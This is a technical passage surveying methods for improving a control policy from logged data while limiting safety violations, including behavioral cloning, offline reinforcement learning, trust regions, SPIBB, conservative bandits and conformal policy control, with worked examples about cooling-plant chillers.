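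This toy machine is unstable when left alone. Surprisingly, the theorem shows that errors can also grow exponentially in systems that settle after any disturbance, both on their own and under the demonstrator's control. If the clone copies the demonstrator closely where the log has data, it must respond in a way that destabilises one of the machines that fit the log equally well. For smooth, deterministic clones, the worst-case error in operation after T steps is at least proportional to 1.05 to the power T times the training error, up to a cap. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps. In systems that are unstable without control, the factor is 2 to the power T, and the bound applies to every method that learns only from recorded demonstrations.

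Simchowitz and colleagues also trained clones on a system designed to show this effect. As training continued, the clones' loss on held-out demonstrations kept falling, but their error when running the system rose. An operator who checked a clone only against the log would therefore have approved a worse controller. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system settled on its own.

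More complex policies, including ones that commit to several actions before observing the state again, reduced the problem. Ordinary cloning also avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states, for instance because random noise disturbed the demonstrator. But disturbing a working system on purpose is a mild form of exploration. These are worst-case results and need not describe a typical machine. Clones of Foster and colleagues' walking figure showed no such growth, even though its actions are continuous.

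### The demonstrator's ceiling

Even a perfect copy of the demonstrator gets no more reward than the demonstrator did, and it breaks constraints as often. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues is relative to the demonstrator, who may perform poorly. The log also has no results for actions that nobody took, such as other values for the cooling-plant settings that never changed.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model that exactly reproduces a mixture of experts never beats the best of them, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. To beat the best expert, the learner has to choose actions at different frequencies from those in the log.

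#### Averaging out errors

An imitator can outperform the people it copies by always playing their most common action. Suppose players choose the best move in a position 40 per cent of the time, and each of many worse moves at most 10 per cent of the time. An exact copy would also choose the best move 40 per cent of the time, but a copy that always plays its most probable move would choose it every time. In practice, designers lower a setting called the temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely actions.

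Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess games from Lichess. They trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the text of game records, capping the player ratings in each model's training data at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The records included moves and results, but not ratings or a statement of the rules. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels. With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on games capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player in their training data.

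The model limited to 1500 did not exceed its limit. The researchers attribute this to stronger players making more similar mistakes, whereas weaker players' mistakes vary more and cancel out. In the common positions they could compare, higher-rated players' moves were less varied. The researchers also say that the effect only removes errors, and is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

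The method is attractive for safety because the agent only takes actions that are common in the log. But it discards rare actions that operators had good reason to take. Suppose operators ran a second chiller on 20 of 100 mornings. Always running one chiller is an improvement if the second was a mistake, but it removes a precaution if operators ran the second because of a weather forecast that the sensors did not record.

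#### Joining good parts of different runs

Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed log, but uses recorded rewards to estimate where each action leads. Suppose one run starts well and fails after the halfway point, while another starts badly, reaches the same halfway state and finishes well. A clone reproduces both faults in proportion to how often they appear in the log, whereas an offline method can join the good start to the good finish. This requires someone to supply the rewards, and the method needs some constraint, such as a penalty on actions that are rare in the log.

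*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on robot-manipulation tasks, using equal amounts of data. The noisy data included failed attempts by an imperfect version of the expert.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline learning, expert data | Offline learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
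| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

In all three tasks, changing the data brought a larger gain than changing the method. The comparison includes no clone trained on the noisy data, so it does not isolate the effect of joining runs. It also measures the learner against a clone rather than the expert, so it is weaker evidence than the chess result that a learner can outperform its demonstrators. Results on expert data in other tasks were mixed. Cloning did better at opening a door from human demonstrations, by 86 to 79 per cent, though the margins of error overlap.

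Two features of this result limit its use when a violation stops deployment. Failed attempts seem to have been the valuable part of the data, and an operator who removes agents after one failure will have few of them. The theoretical advantage of offline learning on expert data also depends on most states having many acceptable actions, with only a few states where the choice is critical. Kumar and colleagues give walking along a cliff as a case where this condition fails, because one wrong step anywhere ends the run. A deployment with a forced stop has the same problem wherever a single action can cause a violation.

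#### Imitating only the good episodes

A simpler way to use rewards is to clone only the highest-scoring runs. This can remove a poor demonstrator's influence, but it leaves less data to learn from. Keeping the best 10 per cent of 1,000 runs leaves 100, and the part of Kumar and colleagues' error bound that comes from unfamiliar states becomes ten times as large. When every run already comes from an expert, filtering only weakens the guarantee. Filtering also cannot combine the good parts of two bad runs.

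Filtering can also raise the violation rate. Suppose half the runs in a log use a cautious action that always earns 1, and half use a risky one that earns 2 with probability 95 per cent and otherwise causes a violation and earns 0. The violation rate in the log is 2.5 per cent. The best-scoring half contains no violations, but 95 per cent of its runs used the risky action, so a clone of that half will cause violations in 4.75 per cent of runs. The designer can detect this by applying likelihood ratios to the full log, which gives the same 4.75 per cent.

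## Leaving the reference policy by a bounded amount

A designer can compromise between copying the reference policy and exploring freely by starting from the reference policy and changing it only as far as the evidence supports. Methods that do this differ mainly in how the change is measured and what qualifies as evidence.

### Adding noise to a working controller

The simplest method adds random noise to the reference policy's actions and keeps the changes that work better. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) first clones a hand-written controller by storing a list of states and the action the controller took in each. When the agent reaches a new state, it finds the nearest state on the list. If the two are close enough, the agent takes the stored action plus some noise. Otherwise the original controller takes over until the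 agent is back in familiar states. After a run that scores close to the best so far, the agent stores the changed actions that turned out better than expected.

One test used a simulated car that had to park without hitting a wall or an obstacle. The controller always took the long way round the obstacle. Steering commands ranged from −1 to 1. With no added noise, the car never crashed in 500 attempts and never improved. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0009 brought a slight improvement, still without a crash. At 0.09, the agent found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and earned the most reward, but it crashed 79 times on average. At 0.9, it crashed far more often and earned less.

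García and Fernández advise users to start with very little noise and increase it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. Users therefore find the limit by exceeding it. At the 0.09 setting, about one attempt in six ended in a crash, so an operator who withdrew the car after its first crash would probably have done so long before it learned the shorter route.

The reference policy's safety also depended on how precise the steering was. When the researchers made it less precise, the cloned controller crashed repeatedly, even without exploration noise.

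### A bound on the loss from a small change

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) developed a theory of this approach. Its algorithm, conservative policy iteration, uses data from the old policy to find a promising candidate, then mixes a little of that candidate into the old policy. The version of the paper's bound below is for runs of T steps.

The advantage of an action is the extra total reward the agent expects from taking that action once and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. As in the argument for DAgger, the new policy can replace the old one a step at a time, and each replacement adds the advantage of one more action. The total gain is therefore the sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions in the states that the *new* policy visits.

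The old data cover only the states that the old policy visits. The agent can limit how far it strays from those states by following the candidate policy with a small probability m at each step and the old policy otherwise. It stays in familiar states until it first follows the candidate, just as a clone does until its first mistake. The probability that it has followed the candidate before step t is at most m(t − 1). Let ε be the largest absolute value of the candidate's average advantage in any state. An estimate of the candidate's advantage at step t from the old data is then off by at most 2εm(t − 1).

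The agent follows the candidate only a fraction m of the time, so both the gain and the error at each step are multiplied by m. If G is the candidate's total advantage over a run, measured in the old policy's states, adding up the steps gives

true gain ≥ mG − m²εT(T − 1).

The gain grows in proportion to m and the penalty in proportion to its square, so a small enough change always helps if G is positive. But the change may have to be very small. With T = 10, G = 1 and ε = 0.5, the bound is m − 45m², which guarantees an improvement only if the agent follows the candidate less than 2.2 per cent of the time. The guaranteed gain is largest, at 0.006, when the agent follows the candidate about 1.1 per cent of the time.

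A forced stop makes this worse by increasing ε. If one wrong action can forfeit all ten steps' reward, ε may be 10 instead of 0.5, and the limit on m falls to 0.11 per cent. The same argument with safety cost in place of reward gives an upper limit on the additional violations.

After each small change, the algorithm collects new data and repeats the process until no candidate has a worthwhile advantage. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) points out that this procedure assumes the agent can restart at will from a chosen range of states. That is easy in a simulator, but an agent that has been withdrawn from service cannot restart.

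### Trust regions and KL penalties

The argument also covers new policies that are not mixtures. Let D be the total variation distance, which is the smallest possible probability that the two policies choose different actions in the same state, taken at the state where they differ most. If Aₘₐₓ is the largest advantage of any single action, positive or negative, the same steps give

true gain ≥ G − 2D²AₘₐₓT(T − 1).

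A standard result called Pinsker's inequality states that D² is at most half the KL divergence. In the earlier example, where the reference policy runs one chiller with probability 0.8 and the new policy with probability 0.5, D² is 0.09 and half the KL divergence is 0.11. Substituting gives

true gain ≥ G − AₘₐₓT(T − 1) × KL.

A designer can maximise the right-hand side directly, which amounts to penalising KL divergence, or maximise G while keeping the KL divergence below a fixed limit. The policies within that limit form a trust region, so called because the old data are still a reasonable guide there. Trust region policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm from 2015, takes the second approach.

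In practice, the penalty derived from the theory is so large that the policy hardly changes. Engineers therefore choose a looser limit by trial and error, and usually apply it to the average KL divergence over states instead of the largest. The algorithm can then work well, but the bound no longer guarantees that each step improves the policy. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes a related problem with neural networks, which is that the usual guarantees hold only when the agent can store a separate value for nearly every state. It proposes algorithms meant to restore the guarantees for any kind of approximation.

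For a single decision, the KL penalty has an exact solution. If Q(a) is the estimated value of action a and λ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy chooses a with probability proportional to

reference probability of a × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose the reference policy runs two chillers 20 per cent of the time and one the rest of the time, and the estimated value of running two is 1 higher. The new policy runs two chillers 22 per cent of the time with λ = 10, 40 per cent with λ = 1, and 93 per cent with λ = 0.25. An action that the reference policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its estimated value.

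### Testing a candidate on old data

High-confidence policy improvement (Thomas et al., 2015) requires a candidate policy to pass a statistical test before deployment. The designer estimates the candidate's reward from the log, subtracts a margin for statistical error, and checks that the result is at least as high as the reference policy's reward.

The estimate uses likelihood ratios. For a run of several steps, the designer multiplies the ratios of all its actions and weights the run's total reward by the product. The average of the weighted rewards is correct in expectation and requires no model of the environment, but its variance can be high. If the candidate runs two chillers half the time and the reference policy does so 20 per cent of the time, a ten-step run with two chillers throughout has a weight of 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. The reference policy produces such a run about once in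 ten million runs. The estimate therefore depends heavily on runs that the log probably does not contain.

The average squared weight gives a rough measure of the loss of information. At each step it is

0.5²/0.8 + 0.5²/0.2 = 1.56,

and over ten independent steps it is 1.56 to the power 10, or about 87. A thousand recorded runs are then worth about as much as 11 or 12 runs of the candidate itself. Over 20 steps the figure is about 7,500, and the thousand runs are worth less than one. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the data requirement of such methods grows exponentially with the length of the run.

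The average squared weight grows more slowly when the policy changes less at each step. If the candidate runs two chillers 25 per cent of the time, the average reaches 87 only after 288 steps, a full day of five-minute decisions. The method can therefore be used to approve a large policy change for a short task or a slight change for a long one.

### Keeping the old probabilities where data are few

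Laroche and colleagues' method, Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), avoids long products of ratios. It counts how often each action appears in the log in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the reference policy. It gives all the remaining probability to the action that looks best among those whose counts reach the threshold.

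The table uses the values and probabilities from an example by Laroche and colleagues, with counts added for a state that appears 40 times in the log. The threshold is 10.

| Action | Count | Estimated value | Reference policy | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

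An ordinary learner would always choose D, which has the highest estimated value but only eight trials. SPIBB keeps the probabilities of A and D unchanged and moves B's probability to C. This raises the average by 0.4 × (3 − 2) = 0.4. If the true value of D is −10, the improvement is still 0.4, because SPIBB and the reference policy choose D equally often, while the ordinary learner gets −10 every time. The looser variant can also drop an action with few trials if its estimated value is low, but it can never choose such an action more often than the reference policy does.

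In a small simulated grid, Laroche and colleagues generated datasets and trained policies on them 100,000 times. Ordinary learning improved on the reference policy on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, because some actions appeared only once or twice in the data and looked good by luck. Even the worst 1 per cent of policies from the looser variant did better than the reference policy. The strict variant did almost as well, with a slight exception when the threshold was low and there were only ten recorded runs.

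Only the strict version has a guarantee, and that guarantee is too loose to be useful at the thresholds used in the experiments. With 95 per cent confidence, a threshold of 10 and the grid's 25 states, the formula allows a loss of up to 181, less the estimated improvement, on a task where the reward is at most 1. Reducing the 181 to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental, and it comes from environments much simpler than a building.

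Those experiments also measured reward, and a threshold that works for reward can be far too low for rare violations. Action C has 12 trials in the table. Even if none of them ended in a violation, the designer can be 95 per cent confident only that the violation rate is below about 22 per cent, yet SPIBB more than doubles how often the agent takes C. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent would take the 299 trials without a violation calculated earlier.

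### Saving up for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, allow new trials but limit their total cost. The agent has a default arm with average reward μ₀ and K alternatives with unknown averages. After every round t, the sum of the average rewards of the arms it has played must be at least

(1 − α)μ₀t,

where α is the share of the default reward that the user is willing to lose. Their example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can never afford to be more than 10 per cent behind the revenue of its current one.

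The agent tracks its surplus above this limit. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it needs 0.45 per round, so each round with the default arm adds 0.05 to the surplus. An untested arm might earn nothing, so the agent must first build up a surplus of 0.45, which takes nine rounds with the default arm. As evidence accumulates, the agent can replace the assumption of zero reward with a higher lower bound, and it then needs less surplus to experiment. An arm that averages 0.6 adds 0.15 to the surplus per round on average.

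In each round, the algorithm picks an arm by the usual optimistic rule. It plays that arm if the account would stay above zero even under the pessimistic estimates, and otherwise plays the default arm. The constraint adds regret of order K/(αμ₀), up to a logarithmic factor, to that of ordinary optimistic exploration. A simpler plan, which saves enough at the start to cover all later exploration, multiplies the whole regret by 1/(αμ₀) in the worst case.

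Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this cost in every environment. Under mild conditions, any algorithm that meets the constraint, even if only in expectation and only at the end of n rounds, has in some environment an expected regret of at least the larger of

K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2.

The second term applies even without a safety constraint. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and μ₀ = 0.5, it is about 28. The first term is 1.6 when α is 10 per cent and 155 when α is 0.1 per cent. A modest safety margin therefore adds little in this model, but a very strict one can add several times as much as learning itself.

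*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) shows that caution sacrifices less reward when the reference policy is close to the best, since the agent loses little while it builds up the margin it needs to explore. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) found that this kind of algorithm is often too cautious in practice and follows the reference policy for a very long time before it explores.

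Sublinear regret is possible here, unlike in the survival bandit, because the constraint applies to expected rewards and bad luck cannot end the run. A company can therefore satisfy the constraint and still run out of money. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the agent actually receives, but assumes that the default arm always gives the same known reward, so the agent can always rebuild its margin above the constraint without risk.

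Letting an agent offset poor rounds with reward it gained earlier suits an operator who judges it on its total results. It does not help if a single violation stops the deployment, because earlier good results cannot make up for the violation. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) is stricter and requires the expected reward in every round to reach a set share of the reference policy's reward. The agent then cannot use earlier reward to offset a poor round and can try only actions that it already expects to be nearly good enough.

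### Pessimism when no new data will come

An offline agent cannot run experiments to correct a mistaken estimate. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action has averaged 0.6 over 1,000 trials, so its true average is probably between 0.56 and 0.64. Another has averaged 0.9 over four trials, and its true average could be anywhere from 0.29 to 1. An optimistic agent that can experiment tries the second action and soon finds out if it is bad. An offline agent that made the same choice would deploy the action without testing it first. A pessimistic agent compares the lower ends of the ranges and chooses the first action.

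SPIBB is pessimistic in that it keeps the old behaviour where data is lacking. Other offline methods build pessimism into the learning algorithm. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions outside the log, while batch-constrained Q-learning chooses only from actions that a model of the recorded behaviour would produce. TD3+BC adds a behaviour-cloning term to the objective.

A method that is too pessimistic can fail to learn the task. In tests by Laroche and colleagues, one method chose the policy with the best worst-case result over all environments compatible with the data. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were most plentiful, and ignored the goal.

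Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) argue in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that a policy close to the log can still be unsafe, because the log may contain unsafe behaviour. They therefore start from a behaviour policy that they assume stays within a safe set of states. This policy can be mediocre, but it must be random enough to try different actions within the set. It can collect new data, or the designer can estimate it from a log without unsafe states. The agent then learns the value of each action with a KL penalty for leaving the behaviour policy, and its final policy follows the exponential formula given earlier.

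In FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice, the learned policy reached the goal more often than the behaviour policy that supplied its data. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the method learned to perform optimally from suboptimal behaviour when the actions were discrete. When the researchers had to estimate a behaviour policy for continuous actions from recorded data, the result was overly cautious and performed poorly.

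Safety during training depends on the assumption about the behaviour policy, and Lim and colleagues accept a small probability of unsafe states in practice. The final policy has no separate safety guarantee. To keep the KL divergence finite, the method gives every action a small reference probability, including those the behaviour policy never takes. In FrozenLake, the estimated value of those untried actions stayed at its initial zero, which made them look worse than the good actions, whose values were positive. If every reward were negative, as in the cooling plants, an initial zero would make untried actions look best, and only the KL penalty would discourage the agent from taking them.

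### Who chooses the distance

Each of these methods has a number that sets how far the agent may depart from the reference policy: the amount of noise, the KL limit or penalty weight, the count threshold, or the share α. In conservative bandits, α has a direct meaning for the user. The other numbers do not correspond to a violation rate that an operator could approve, and results can be very sensitive to them. In Laroche and colleagues' comparison, a method that subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions worked very well on average with a penalty weight of 0.003, but it behaved like ordinary learning at 0.002 and below and learned to avoid the goal at 0.004 and above.

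Laroche and colleagues could find the right value because they had a simulator and 100,000 repetitions. An operator whose agent is removed from deployment after one violation cannot search this way. Pinsker's inequality gives a safe but very strict limit. If the KL divergence over the whole run is at most 0.0002, the probability of a violation in a run rises by at most one percentage point. Spread evenly over 288 steps, that divergence would let the cooling agent raise its use of two chillers from 20 per cent of the time to about 20.05 per cent. Most useful changes are larger than that, so the designer needs some evidence of how risk grows with distance from the reference policy. Conformal policy control is an attempt to get this evidence from data collected under the reference policy.

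## Conformal policy control: setting the permitted change from data

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a risk tolerance α, the largest average violation rate they will accept, instead of choosing how far a new, optimised policy may depart from the reference policy. Data from the reference policy then determine that distance. The method works with any new policy, however it was trained, as long as the agent can calculate the probability of each action under both policies. The agent does not know what an action will do, but it can use these probabilities to calculate exactly how much more often the new policy would take it, and so reweight old results by likelihood ratios.

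### Why the best-looking candidate is a biased choice

A designer could use likelihood ratios to estimate the violation rates of many candidate policies, then deploy the most ambitious one whose estimated rate meets the limit. But every estimate contains random error, and this search favours candidates whose errors make them look safer than they are.

Suppose the tolerance is 15 per cent and ten candidates all have a true violation rate of 20 per cent. If each estimate is as precise as 50 independent trials, each candidate has a 19 per cent chance of appearing to meet the tolerance. If the errors are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one candidate appears to meet it. Estimates from a single log share some of their errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. The estimate for the chosen candidate is therefore usually too low, even when each estimate is correct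 on average.

The designer could test the chosen candidate on held-out data, but this leaves less data for everything else, and the candidate may fail the test. Prinster and colleagues instead make the choice part of the statistical procedure, using a technique called conformal risk control.

### Ordinary conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses one setting of a system, λ, so that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. Suppose a program checks a language model's answers to medical questions and deletes every claim with a confidence score below λ. The loss is 1 if a false claim remains in the answer and 0 otherwise. The designer has n past answers with known errors and picks the smallest λ for which

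(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on past answer i, and B is the largest possible loss, used in place of the unknown loss on the next answer. With 99 past answers and a tolerance of 5 per cent, the chosen λ may leave false claims in at most four of them, since (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05.

The proof starts with a designer who also knows the loss on the next answer and picks the smallest λ that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 answers at or below α. If every order of the answers is equally likely, the next answer is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is that average. The real designer doesn't know the next loss and must assume it is as large as possible, so they pick a λ at least as large. A larger λ deletes more claims and cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

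The last step fails if the loss can rise with λ. Suppose the loss is the share of remaining claims that are false, and an answer contains a false claim with a score of 0.9 and two true ones with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.65 keeps all three, so the share is a third. Raising the threshold to 0.75 increases the share to a half, and raising it to 0.85 leaves only the false claim. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that for losses that can rise with λ, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose. The paper's remedy is to replace each loss with the largest value it takes at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the filter much too strict.

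Prinster and colleagues start at the strictest setting and relax it until the average, including the worst-case term, would exceed α, so every setting stricter than the chosen one has also passed the test. They prove that the expected loss is then at most α + Kε, where K is the fastest rate at which any loss can change with λ, and ε is the average change in the chosen λ when one past case replaces another. The expected loss can still exceed α, and they construct a case with three loss functions in which it is 1.5α.

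In parallel work, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) also shows that the excess over α depends on how stable the choice of setting is. One of its bounds covers any loss between 0 and 1, provided the strictest setting never causes a loss. With 101 possible settings, this bound limits the excess to 7.5 percentage points for 1,000 past cases and 0.8 points for 100,000. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also limits the excess for bounded losses.

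### Clipping the new policy

A filter has a threshold that affects the loss directly, but many safety constraints have nothing similar. If a laboratory cannot produce a certain protein, no setting makes it producible. Prinster and colleagues therefore put the adjustable setting, which they call β, in the policy. In each situation, the clipped policy chooses action a with probability proportional to

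min(new policy's probability of a, β × reference policy's probability of a).

The agent then rescales these numbers to add up to 1. When β is small enough, the second term is smaller for every action, and the result is exactly the reference policy. When β is very large, the result is the new policy.

Suppose the reference policy takes two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the new policy takes them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The first action never causes a violation and the second does so half the time. The violation rates are then 5 per cent for the reference policy and 35 per cent for the new one. For β between 1/3 and 7, the clipped policy gives the first action a weight of 0.3 and the second a weight of 0.1β, so its violation rate is

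0.5 × 0.1β / (0.3 + 0.1β) = 0.5β / (3 + β).

| β | Probability of second action | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1.29 | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 7 or more | 70% | 35% |

If the tolerance is 15 per cent, the best value of β is 9/7, or about 1.29. The clipped policy takes the second action three times as often as the reference policy, not 1.29 times, because the rescaling raises both probabilities.

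Like a KL penalty, the method can make rare actions common but cannot introduce actions the reference policy never takes. This restriction matters more for the hand-written rules at a cooling plant than for a language model, which gives nearly every sequence of words some probability.

### Searching for β

The designer of a real system has to estimate the violation rates. They first run the reference policy and record its actions and any violations. They then use one part of this data to train the new policy and the other part, the calibration data, to set β.

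For each value of β, the weight wᵢ of a recorded action is its probability under the clipped policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Let lᵢ be the loss from that action and w_max the largest weight that the next action could have. The clipped policy passes if

(w₁l₁ + … + wₙlₙ + w_max × B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max) ≤ α.

The search begins with the smallest β and stops just before the first value that fails. If the smallest value fails, the agent keeps the reference policy.

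Suppose the calibration data from the earlier example contain 100 actions. Ten are the second action, and five of those ten caused violations. The worst-case term treats the next action as another second action that causes a violation. The search stops at a β of about 1.03, where the true violation rate is 12.8 per cent. With 20 actions in the same proportions it stops at 0.58, and with 1,000 it stops at 1.26, close to the ideal 1.29. A shorter log therefore leads to a smaller change without any adjustment by the designer.

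The ordinary method does not apply because risk does not always rise with β. Suppose the reference policy takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the new policy takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Only B is risky, and it leads to a violation half the time. The violation rate is 5 per cent for the reference policy, 20 per cent at β = 2 and 10 per cent for the new policy. With a tolerance of 15 per cent, the search stops at about β = 0.75 even with unlimited data, because the agent accepts a setting only if all the smaller ones also pass. The agent therefore forgoes some improvement, although the new policy itself would be acceptable.

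### Rejecting actions before taking them

For a language model, the agent cannot rescale the probabilities directly, because there are far too many possible sequences to add up. It uses rejection sampling instead. The new policy proposes an action, and the agent accepts it with probability

min(1, β × reference probability / new probability).

If the agent rejects the proposal, it draws another. In the two-action example with β = 1.29, the agent always accepts the first action and accepts the second 18 per cent of the time. It accepts about 43 per cent of proposals, and 70 per cent of the accepted ones are the first action, as intended. A rejected proposal uses only computing time because the agent never carries it out. When β is small, drawing proposals from the reference policy usually leads to fewer rejections.

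### The guarantee and its approximations

The proof follows the earlier one, with weights in place of equal chances. Put the next action and its result together with all the earlier ones, and forget the order. The probability that any given item is the next one is its weight divided by the total, so the weighted average loss is the expected loss. A designer who knew the next result could choose a β that keeps this average within α. The real designer assumes the worst and chooses a β no larger than that. But the chosen β also depends on which item is still unseen, so the proof has to limit how much it can change when another item takes that place. The result is

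expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration example replaces another. Clipping keeps the effect of such a change small, since a 10 per cent increase in β changes the probability of any action by at most 10 per cent. The smoothness of the policy is therefore a consequence of the method. The stability of β is still an assumption.

The theorem allows a risk above the user's tolerance, α, unless ε is zero, although the abstract describes the method as provably enforcing that tolerance. If ε is 5 per cent, the limit for a tolerance of 15 per cent is 19.25 per cent. For a tolerance of 1 per cent it is 5.95 per cent, almost six times what the user chose. These are upper limits, and the true risk may be much lower. β can also be unstable when violations are rare. In the log of 100 actions, changing one safe result of the second action to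 a violation lowers β from 1.03 to 0.84.

A designer can compensate by running the procedure with a stricter tolerance. Prinster and colleagues prove that this achieves α for losses with an adjustable threshold when the designer knows K, and they state that a similar result holds for policies.

The theorem also assumes exact weights. When the data come from several successive policies, computing these weights requires summing over every order in which the data could have arrived, and 20 examples have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. The researchers therefore treat all earlier policies as a single mixture. The approximation changes nothing in the first round, when all the data come from the reference policy. They also estimate w_max from a sample of proposed actions. If the sample misses a rare action with a larger weight, the safety margin can be too small. In the first round, no weight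 can exceed β divided by the sum used for rescaling (3 in the two-action example), so a cautious designer could use that figure instead.

### Four experiments

The first experiment tests the extended risk control on medical answers and does not involve a changing policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 4,850 questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, then labelled a claim false if it found no support for it in a reference answer, so the results depend on its judgement. The loss was the share of retained claims that were false. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept this share at or below the limit, for limits from 0.5 to 10 per cent. It retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

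In the second experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in order to predict the movement of a robot arm, the noise of an aircraft wing or people's use of medical care. It was more likely to choose records for which its predictions were uncertain. The researchers marked unusual records as likely to violate an artificial constraint, so this way of choosing led the program towards violations. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, policy control kept the violation rate within the limit while the prediction error fell. Each run started with about ten calibration examples, which is evidence that the method can work with little data when the tolerance is high.

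In some cases, the controlled program predicted better than the uncontrolled one. Prinster and colleagues suggest that it learned more efficiently by avoiding infeasible records. The experiment's design probably contributed, because it gave infeasible records noisier measurements.

The third experiment is closest to the problem of improving a policy over many rounds. A small language model had to write sequences of 32 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 32, that contained certain hidden patterns. The task imitates protein design. Some pairs of adjacent symbols made a sequence infeasible, which represents a protein that a laboratory could not produce. The reference policy was trained on about 100,000 sequences found by a simple evolutionary search. The researchers then improved it over 20 rounds with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. They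 chose this method because earlier work had found that it often produces infeasible sequences.

Without control, more than 80 per cent of the sequences were soon infeasible. With control, the user could set this rate through α, and the scores still improved over time. Tolerances above 60 per cent gave the best results, slightly better than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer tests on infeasible sequences. A failure rate of 60 per cent may be acceptable when each failure wastes one laboratory test, but at that rate an agent that has to stop after a violation would rarely get past its second attempt.

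An appendix compares policy control with constrained Bayesian optimisation, which models an unknown function and its constraint to choose the next point to test. The reference policy sampled points mostly inside the permitted region but away from the best point. The researchers ran the standard method at three temperatures, which set how randomly it chose points. It violated the constraint well over 40 per cent of the time at all three, and lowering the temperature helped only slightly in the early rounds. Adding policy control with a tolerance of 40 per cent kept the violation rate below that level, with similar or better reward. The standard method has no tolerance setting, so the comparison shows the value of having one. The researchers might still have found an acceptable temperature with more tuning.

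### From an average risk to a deployment that lasts

Prinster and colleagues motivate the method with agents that users must take offline after a violation. But in their experiments the agents kept running after violations, and the guarantee limits the average violation rate. A medical system with an average violation rate of 1 per cent could have a rate of 0.5 per cent for 95 per cent of patients and 10.5 per cent for the rest. The researchers reply that an average is the natural guarantee for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population. They accept that it is less informative about a particular action in a particular case, and that stronger guarantees would need more assumptions or more conservative limits.

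The guarantee also averages over the calibration data that the designer might have collected. In the two-action example with 100 recorded actions, the average violation rate over all possible logs is about 14 per cent, within the tolerance of 15. But about 36 per cent of logs contain so few violations by chance that the method chooses a policy with a true rate above 15 per cent. An operator calibrates once and cannot tell whether the log is one of these. A high-confidence test like the one described earlier would limit the probability of this error, though it would usually permit a smaller change. Such a test also approves or rejects a policy as it is, whereas policy control can deploy a restricted version of a policy that would fail the test.

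The distribution of situations must also be the same for both policies. This is a reasonable assumption for separate medical questions. But in a building, a new policy also changes which states occur, and the weights correct only for the change in actions. A designer could treat a whole day of control as one action, but the product of the likelihood ratios could then become so large that the search would probably stop very close to the reference policy.

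If the situations change for outside reasons, such as the weather, the researchers advise recalibrating with new data or accepting some loss of control over the risk. They suggest using statistical monitoring to detect the change. Recalibration works for a system that can keep running while it collects the data. If the first sign of a change is a violation that ends the deployment, it comes too late for that agent, though the reference policy could still collect data for a successor.

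Even when every condition holds, limiting the risk per action does not keep an agent in service for long. At a risk of 1 per cent per action, the agent has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 independent actions without a violation. That chance is higher if violations cluster, but the guarantee holds whether or not they do.

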